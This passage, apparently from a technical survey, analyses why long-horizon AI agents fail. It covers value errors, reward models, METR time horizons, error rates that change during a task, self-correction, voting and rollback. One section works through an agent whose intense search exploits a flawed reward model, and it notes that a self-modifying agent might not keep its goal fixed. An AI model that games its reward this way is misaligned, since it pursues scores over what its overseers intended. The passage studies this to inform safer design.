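Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL) decides at each recorded action whether to extend the target. It samples a few alternative actions, typically four, from a model of the recorded behaviour. If the recorded action's estimated value is at least as high as that of every alternative, the target continues through that action to the next reward. Otherwise the target stops there and uses a value estimate. This tends to end the target before a poor action can distort it.

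When the combination-lock recordings included wrong moves, HQL had lower value errors than either one-step or 64-step targets at every length. Xu and colleagues then tested it on six groups of simulated robot tasks lasting 500 to 4,000 steps, with a million updates on recordings followed by a million steps of practice. HQL reached an average success rate of 74 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the best ungated learner, which used eight-step targets. Removing the gate from HQL made it the weakest method on average.

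On a second benchmark, with tasks of up to 5,000 steps, a version that treats 25 actions as one decision reached 82 per cent. Versions with ungated targets of 100 and 200 steps reached 53 and 46 per cent. These figures come from one training run per task.

HQL succeeded without making its targets much longer. In the first set of tasks, 77 per cent of targets covered one step, 17 per cent covered two, and none covered more than six. The average was about 1.3 steps, which by the formula above would reduce accumulated random errors by only about 12 per cent. That is far too little to explain the gap in success rates, unless the few longer targets fell where they mattered most. Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from choosing the right targets to extend. Their results are strong evidence that better targets help on long tasks, but weaker evidence that chain length was the main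 problem.

### Wrong goals

An agent with a goal error pursues the wrong reward, whereas the agents so far pursued the right one and misjudged how much of it lay ahead. If the wrong reward is never off by more than ε at any step, no policy's discounted total can be off by more than ε/(1−γ). As with a flawed world model, the bound doubles when the agent uses this reward to choose its policy, so the agent loses at most 2ε/(1−γ).

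That is a loss of 2ε per step. With ε = 0.01 and rewards of up to 1 point, the agent loses at most 2 per cent of the largest possible total, whether its effective horizon is 100 steps or 1,000. Singh and Yee prove that such an error simply adds to the loss from wrong value estimates. The result assumes that the goal stays fixed, but an agent that can modify itself might not keep it fixed.

It also assumes that the error is small everywhere, which is rarely true of a learned *reward model*. Designers train the model to predict human judgments, usually from examples of ordinary behaviour, so it may be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare cases. An agent that searches hard for high scores is likely to find those cases, just as a planner can exploit errors in its world model.

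Suppose an agent's plans are worth between 0 and 1 point, with every value equally likely. The reward model scores every plan correctly except one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a score of 2. Its average error is only 0.0002. The agent generates a number of plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

| Plans considered | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
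| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

A moderate search improves the outcome, but a very thorough one ruins it even as the score keeps rising. The loss grows because the agent optimizes harder, not because the horizon is longer. A test on a hundred typical plans would almost certainly not reveal the flaw.

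Learned value functions have the same weakness. *Transitive RL* compares its method with two earlier ones that also combine short distances into long ones, but let the learner choose from a very wide range of halfway points. Both earlier methods scored 2 per cent in the maze and zero on the two puzzles, which the paper attributes to overestimated values. The paper's own method considers only halfway points on the recorded path. Replacing these with random states reduced performance substantially, although random states are also less likely to lie on a good route, which could explain some of the drop.

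Xu and colleagues varied the amount of search more directly. When HQL considered 4, 8 or 16 candidate actions, its average success rate was 60, 52 and 46 per cent, respectively. They attribute the decline to the gate, which the same setting also made stricter, although searching too hard could produce a similar decline. Their results on the second benchmark support this explanation. In that test, the agent compared recorded actions with only two alternatives at the gate but chose among 16 when acting, and it still did far better than competing methods.

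## Does the error rate rise as a task gets longer?

Most of the bounds in the earlier sections show how much harm a given error rate does over T steps. For language models, researchers disagree about whether the error rate stays constant during a task. If it does, accuracy on short tasks predicts success on long ones, but if it rises, that prediction will be too high.

### LeCun's argument

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that such models are doomed on long outputs because their errors accumulate. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, writes the argument as an equation. If each token has a chance e of being an error that spoils the answer, an answer of T tokens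 is correct with probability

(1 − e)^T

With e at 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the chance of error is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

The share of correct answers can depend heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose the average error rate is 1 per cent per token. If errors are independent, 37 per cent of 100-token answers are correct. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the runs, where the rate is 10 per cent, then 90 per cent are correct, and that share hardly falls as answers get longer. Miranda also suggests comparing LeCun's equation with a model in which a system can recover from an error with some probability at each step, for example because a proof checker rejects a bad line.

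### Small gains and long tasks

The same equation can also support optimism. Let p be the accuracy per step, and let H be the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run has fallen to one half. Then p^H = 0.5, and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For a stricter standard, such as 80 per cent success, 0.8 takes the place of 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
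|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The first improvement in the table adds 0.9 percentage points of accuracy and the second adds 0.09, yet each makes the achievable task ten times as long. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that single-step tests can make progress look slow while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially. They adopt LeCun's assumptions only for this calculation, and their experiments show that accuracy per step is not constant.

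### A running sum

Long tasks usually require both planning and execution, so a failure could come from either. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total.

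In the test, seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent would take 69 turns to fall below that level.

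Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Because one mistake didn't make all the later turns count as errors, the decline means the models were making new mistakes more often.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

There were two likely causes. The conversation was getting longer, which can itself confuse a model, and it was filling up with wrong answers. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

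When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length itself caused some of the decline. Larger models declined less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model erred on the next turn, and larger models were no less prone to this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, which after a series of wrong sums is likely to be another wrong sum.

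Self-conditioning compounds errors, but its effect may level off. Suppose a model's error rate is 1 per cent plus half the share of its earlier turns that were wrong. Over a long run the rate settles at 2 per cent, because 1 per cent plus half of 2 per cent is 2 per cent. If the model adds nine tenths of that share, the rate settles at 10 per cent. The total loss then grows linearly again, though ten times as fast as without the effect. If each past mistake instead adds a fixed amount to the error rate, the rate keeps climbing until nearly every turn is wrong. The results at turn 100 fit either pattern, because at a fixed turn a larger share of past mistakes also means a larger number of them.

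### Thinking models

The effect disappeared in the *thinking* versions of the Qwen3 models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why thinking models self-condition less. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The thinking models also didn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning about a new turn. Another test gives the second reason some support, because removing earlier turns from the context reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models too. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their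 answers did not remove it completely.

The researchers then measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If their error rates were constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Their accuracy per step would then be about 99.99 and 99.95 per cent, a difference that would be very hard to detect in a test of single steps.

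A sum can in principle be split into parts and added in any order, so this test may overstate how well models do on work that has to proceed in sequence. Sinha and colleagues also say that good results on it are necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks, where there are many possible actions and several plans may be correct.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

The models in that comparison are now more than a year old. The best-known measure of how newer models do on long tasks comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities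 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation built and scored its previous set of 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that can score the result. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it had no reliable times, it used an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempted each task several times, typically six to eight. Each attempt counted as a pass or a fail, and staff reviewed suspicious runs for cheating. Finally,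 METR fitted a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A 27-hour horizon can't be converted into a number of steps like those in the running sum, because it refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, and they take fewer actions. For a thousand-hour task, METR also wants connected work, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem, rather than a thousand separate one-hour problems.

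The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

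Results were also weaker on work that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that the original METR results have a very simple explanation. An agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

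0.5^(t/h)

This is LeCun's equation with human minutes in place of tokens, and h is the agent's half-life. An agent that has survived the first three hours of a task is as likely to survive the next hour as it was the first. A half-life of one hour means a failure rate of 1.15 per cent per minute, and one of 27 hours means 0.043 per cent.

If the error rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be about a third of its half-life. Kwa and colleagues found it to be roughly a fifth, which suggests that success falls off more gradually than a constant error rate would predict.

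Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a *Weibull* curve, which lets the failure rate change along the way. If h is again the length at which half the attempts succeed, the success rate is

0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. The failure rate rises during the task if k is above 1, as in a machine part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for the human professionals. With k = 0.6, an agent's failure rate ten hours into a task would be 40 per cent of its rate after one hour.

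The table compares three agents with the same horizon of ten hours.

| Task length | Success, k = 1 | Success, k = 0.6 | Success, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k raises the success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. The value of k matters most where reliability has to be high. With a constant error rate, this agent would reach 99 per cent success on tasks of about nine minutes, but with k = 0.6 it would do so only on tasks of about half a minute.

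Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote that the constant rate was probably wrong, mainly because k was significantly below 1 for every model. But Hamilton also found that METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull, with each fitting better for seven models. Ord notes that the two curves differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which they predict 99 per cent success, and that the data aren't enough to choose between them.

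### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A falling failure rate would ease worries about compounding, since agents would become less likely to fail the further they got. But Hamilton warns that longer tasks are also generally harder. The curve also compares different tasks, each of which METR runs at only one length, so nobody has observed an agent's failure rate change within a task.

Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. An agent has a half-life of 40 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones, and its failure rate on each kind stays constant as it works. Over the first hour of task length, its success rate falls by about a quarter, from 100 to 74 per cent. Between eight hours and nine, it falls by only about a fiftieth, from 43.7 to 42.9 per cent, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks by eight hours and almost all its remaining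 successes are easy ones. An analyst who fitted a single Weibull curve to these results would wrongly conclude that the agent's failure rate declines as it works on a task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if β is below 1 in METR's formula, a constant, falling or rising failure rate can each reproduce the curve exactly, given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks. β is below 1 when the 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, and Kwa and colleagues reported a ratio of roughly a fifth. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the three explanations, because they predict the same curve at every point.

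There is good evidence that many of METR's tasks are ones a given model either consistently completes or consistently fails. METR says that on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same task by each of 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if success depended only on the task's length and attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian also found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so human completion time is a poor guide to difficulty in that range.

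A few failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the curve, which makes the failure rate appear to fall as a task goes on. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an analysis that counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The curve became steeper, so the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Errors in the human times have a similar effect, and METR estimates that one person in five misses a task's true length by more than a factor of three.

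### Running the same task twice

Repeated attempts at the same task provide information that the curve doesn't. If an agent fails at a constant rate on a given task, it is as likely to succeed in both of two one-hour attempts as in a single two-hour attempt. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for any mixture of them, provided the mixture is the same at both lengths. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent succeeds in both of two attempts at the same one-hour task 61 per cent of the time, and in a single attempt at a two-hour task equally often.

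A single two-hour run is harder than two one-hour runs if the failure rate rises during a task, and easier if it falls. If the rate is constant, the task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, the length at which one attempt succeeds half the time. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría found this fraction to be between two fifths and a half in METR's data. In the Weibull model, that corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means the failure rate rises. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses also corrected for the mix of difficulties and found values of k above 1.

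So the same data have supported a constant, a falling and a rising rate in less than two years. The correction improves on Hamilton's fit because it allows for a difference that clearly exists between tasks. But it assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, success falls steeply with length even when the failure rate within each task is constant, and the correction wrongly produces a rising rate. Zhao proves that final outcomes can seldom reveal this mistake, because as long as longer tasks have lower success rates, one can nearly always construct a model that satisfies the assumption and produces the same results.

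### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao therefore tested the assumption on a task whose steps can be checked one by one. The model starts with a number and at each step multiplies the current value by one listed number and adds another. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, with the same numbers and correct answers. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted 100 such tasks eight times at each length.

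In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had only those steps, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more followed, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. In three repetitions with new tasks or different settings, the drops were 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

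Most of Qwen3-8B's loss of accuracy came from the longer input. When Zhao supplied the numbers for 48 steps but asked for only the first 24 results, accuracy fell nearly as much as in the full task. Asking for all 48 lowered it by only about one more point. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer input accounted for about half of the loss. Zhao also found that accuracy fell even when no calculation depended on the one before.

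The assumption failed for both models, which casts doubt on the rising error rates inferred from METR's data. In five comparisons on Qwen3-8B, methods that used only final outcomes estimated a steeper rise than methods that tracked errors within each run.

The failure rate did still rise as runs went on. If the second half of a 48-step run were no harder than the first, the chance of completing both halves would be the square of the chance of completing the first. The share of perfect runs was about 50 percentage points below that figure in the first experiment, and 13 points below it for gpt-oss-20b over 96 steps. This check compares two points in the same runs, so it needs no assumptions about tasks of different lengths. It is the most direct evidence that a reasoning model's failure rate can increase as it works, though both models are small and the task is artificial.

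### Failure rates and compounding

The failure rate can rise during a task without errors compounding. Zhao recorded only the first wrong step in each run, so earlier mistakes could not have caused the rise. It must have had another source, such as the length of the input or the growing amount of work to keep track of.

On tasks that tolerate no errors, success rates don't show whether an agent's first mistake leads to more. Suppose two agents have the same chance per step of making their first mistake, but only one makes further mistakes because of it. Both fail the task at their first mistake, so their success rates match at every task length, even if one leaves a single wrong entry in a database and the other leaves a thousand.

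Many of METR's tasks let an agent fix a mistake before the end, so success depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how often it fixes them, and how far the unfixed ones spread. An improvement in any one of these can double the time horizon. The doubling every 3.6 months is therefore strong evidence against LeCun's conclusion that long outputs are out of reach, but we can't tell from it which of his assumptions fails.

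Sinha and colleagues' experiment can detect compounding because they kept the turn number fixed and changed only the earlier mistakes. They also report self-conditioning in three more realistic tests: ALFWorld (simulated household chores), GAIA (answering questions with the help of tools) and WebShop (online shopping). A similar experiment on METR's tasks would start an agent halfway through a job, once in a clean workspace and once in one that contains its own earlier mistakes.

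## Can an agent notice and undo its own mistakes?

An agent can make mistakes at a steady rate and still finish a long task, provided it corrects them before they spread. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into three abilities: detection (noticing that a result is wrong), location (finding the step where it first went wrong), and repair (producing the right result).

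An agent can have one of these abilities and lack the others. Suppose the agent in the database migration has copied a customer number incorrectly. It may notice that an invoice shows the wrong address, but blame the invoice program and change that instead. Or it may trace the fault to the customer table, but be unable to correct it because it has already deleted the original.

### When repairs keep up with the damage

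Suppose two later steps use each result, and a wrong result makes both of them wrong unless the agent repairs it first. If the agent detects 80 per cent of its errors in time, locates 80 per cent of those and repairs 80 per cent of the ones it locates, it repairs 51 per cent of all its errors in time. Each wrong result then produces an average of 2 × 0.49, about 0.98, new ones. If each rate is 75 per cent, the agent repairs 42 per cent, and each wrong result produces an average of 1.16 new ones. The table shows the total number of wrong results from one mistake, including the original.

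| Success rate of each ability | Errors stopped in time | Wrong results after 10 rounds of reuse | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 73% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 51% | 9.8 | 22 |
| 75% | 42% | 25 | 570 |

If m later steps use each result, errors compound unless the agent corrects more than 1 − 1/m of them before those steps run. That threshold is half when m is 2 and 80 per cent when m is 5. Later corrections help much less, because correcting a customer number on day three doesn't correct the invoices sent on day two.

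### How often agents recover without help

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models proposed labels for the errors, and three researchers checked every label. Agents recovered from 54.8 per cent of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8 per cent on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78.

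In the example with two uses per result, the desktop rate would be just high enough to keep the damage bounded, and the web rate would be too low. But Duan and colleagues did not measure how many later steps used a wrong result before the agent fixed it.

Agents usually recognised an error about one step after making it, but the time they then took to repair it varied much more. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for a while and then pick the right one.

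Agents did no better when they recovered from only some of their errors than when they recovered from none. They completed 18 per cent of tasks with partial recovery and 21 per cent with none, compared with 60 per cent when they recovered from every error. Recovery may not have caused the higher completion rate, because easy tasks may also produce errors that are easy to fix.

Small models do worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on long conversations that required tool calls. The model recovered from 19 per cent of its wrong steps, and fixed all its errors in only 14 per cent of the runs that contained any.

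### Blind spots

Much of the pessimism about self-correction comes from tests of models that are now old. Li asked three of these models to check their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 per cent of its errors but corrected only 27 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10 per cent and corrected 29 per cent, probably because solving a problem again can give the right answer even if the model missed the error. The recognition scores are limited evidence because the test used only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100 per cent.

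Li also suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct. Li bases this on DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models, which corrected the smallest share of its errors. But it made only 30 errors and corrected five, too few to establish a trend. Duan and colleagues found the opposite within one family of models. On desktop tasks where all the models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64 per cent and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44 per cent.

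In one of the two studies, an agent on a computer sees what its actions did, whereas in the other, a model rereading its own arithmetic gets no new information. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded from earlier research that self-correction works when reliable feedback comes from outside the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also found better results with outside feedback than without it.

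Models can also miss errors in their own replies that they would correct in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same wrong answer in each place. A model that fixes 80 per cent of the errors in the user's message but only 28 per cent of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65 per cent, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, because the usual collections of example answers contain almost no corrections, while those for reasoning models contain many.

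The model could therefore review its work in a fresh session, where the work looks like someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. Another of Tsui's results suggests the benefit could be small. When models saw errors they had actually made, presented as the user's, they caught only 4 to 11 per cent of them. They may have missed the rest because they didn't know the right answer, in which case a second copy of the same model wouldn't know it either.

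### Voting on every step

A system can also control errors without any part of it noticing its own mistakes. In *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Several copies of a part do the same calculation, and another part passes on the majority answer. If each of three copies errs independently 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. The part that counts the votes can fail too, so von Neumann duplicated the counting. His method works only if the parts are already fairly reliable.

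*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models in a system called MAKER. MAKER's task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers allowed no errors.

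MAKER used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini for each move. The prompt contained a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The next call received that position but not the rest of the history, so the model had no long series of earlier answers to confuse it.

The system repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins by k, and swap the right and wrong votes. The wrong answer now wins by k, and the new sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1−p)/p)^k. This is true of every winning sequence, so the right answer wins with probability

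1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

With p at 99 per cent, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99^k to 1.

| Required lead, k | Error rate per step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

So k = 3 gives about one error per million steps and k = 4 about one per hundred million. The average number of votes per step rises only from 3.1 to 4.1. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was closer to one in a thousand, so k = 3 was enough, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error.

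The method depends on splitting the task into very small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, a model with 99 per cent accuracy per move would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. Two attempts would rarely agree, and the cost would be many thousands of times as high.

### What voting requires

Voting helps only if repeated calls don't make the same mistake, and a single step where they do can spoil a million-step task. Suppose 60 per cent of the model's answers at one step are the same wrong one. With k = 3, the right answer wins only 23 per cent of the time, and with k = 4 this falls to 16 per cent.

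MAKER's errors were partly correlated. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these correlated errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly a tenth of the time.

Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers agree. MAKER required exact matches, which suits a puzzle where the given strategy allows only one right move. But two engineers might propose different, equally good ways to reorganise a database, and exact matching would count these as separate answers. Because the prompt supplied the strategy, the experiment tested how reliably the model carries out a plan, not whether it can make one. Voting doesn't always help much even on simple steps, as Sinha and colleagues found with their running sum.

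### Learning from the student's own mistakes

DAgger, which teaches a learner what to do in the states its own mistakes lead to, also works for language models. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train agents that fix bugs in real software. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in programming.

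At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher's share of turns shrinks during training. As in the original DAgger, the student trains on the action the teacher would take in each state.

The table gives the share of tasks solved out of 466 from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On-policy distillation also trains the student in states it reaches itself, but the teacher takes none of the turns.

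| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger led the next best method by about 18 tasks for the smaller student and 17 for the larger. On 100 other tasks held out from the training collection, it led by one task for the smaller student and three for the larger.

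Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in states the student had reached. During cloning, this gap fell to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This supports the explanation that DAgger reduces covariate shift. But they did not count recoveries, so some of the gain may come from the student making fewer mistakes rather than recovering from them.

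### Auditing the state of the task

A long-running agent usually keeps its own record of what it has finished. If it wrongly records a step as done, every later plan starts from that mistake. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) divides the work among three roles to prevent this. A manager keeps the record and sets the next subtask but cannot use the computer. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context. An auditor then checks the result, and may look at files and screens but not change them. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

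With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the share of tasks completed rose from 51.8 to 80.7 per cent on WeaveBench, which mixes screen and command-line work. It rose from 69.7 to 77.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line, and from 2.8 to 8.3 per cent on the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0. With Claude Opus 4.7, the system completed 12 of 34 OSWorld tasks instead of 7. In both OSWorld comparisons, the agents being compared also controlled the computer in different ways.

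In one WeaveBench task, an ordinary agent kept retrying an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. The audited system recorded the failure and identified for the next executor which evidence was still missing.

With the extra checking, the system used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24 per cent fewer on Terminal-Bench. Ma and colleagues compare whole systems, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the audits, the fresh contexts or the manager's planning. The auditor is also the same model as the executor. It can notice a missing file, but it may accept a wrong calculation for the same reason the executor made it.

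### Going back to an earlier state

An agent that notices an error may also need to undo the damage to its workspace before continuing. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and files before each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note, and the agent continues from there.

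The test used 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 interdependent requirements. After each submission, a program showed the agent the first requirement it had failed, so the agent did not have to detect errors alone. The table gives GPT-5.4's results with parts of the system removed.

| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
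| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Without the note, or without restoring the files, the agent did worse than if it had never rewound. If an agent's context is rewound but its files stay changed, it has a false picture of its workspace, a world-model error created by the recovery itself.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had ended in failure and gave identical copies to an ordinary agent and to one that could rewind. The ordinary agent rescued 4 runs and the agent that could rewind rescued 15, so most still failed even with rewinding.

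### Repairing part of a plan

Rewinding discards good work along with bad. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (Song and Cai, 2027) instead introduces ReCore, a method that tries to repair only the part of a plan that spreads errors. ReCore represents the plan as a network in which each step points to the steps that use its result. It starts from a step that has a large error and strongly influences its neighbours, then adds neighbouring steps to the repair as long as each addition lowers the factor by which the remaining errors grow. This factor plays the same role as L in the earlier recursion.

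In simulated plans of about 26 steps, repairing only the largest visible error left a mean squared error of 185 after errors had spread for another 32 steps. Tracing the damage downstream and repairing the steps it reached reduced this to 61. ReCore repaired about eight steps and reduced it to 6.3. ReCore's error rose to 13.8 without the test for the growth factor, and to 210 when it repaired only its starting step.

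Finding the original faulty step remained difficult. GPT-4o mini, an old model, named it in half of the trials when it saw only the steps ReCore selected, and in 24 per cent when it saw the whole plan. ReCore's selection also included the faulty step in 24 of 30 failure logs from multi-agent language-model systems, compared with 18 for a method that selects every step within two links of a suspicious one.

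The simulated repairs were easier than real ones. ReCore was given the size of the error at each step, and the simulation corrected the steps ReCore selected. A real agent would have to detect the errors and work out the right results.

### Steps that cannot be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which the system can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can only partly restore. AgentRewind restores files in one folder, but it can't unsend a message or reverse a call to another company's service. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys agents with long-term memory and finds that rollback is the rarest capability it examines. Systems that can undo outside effects, such as payments, are rarer still.

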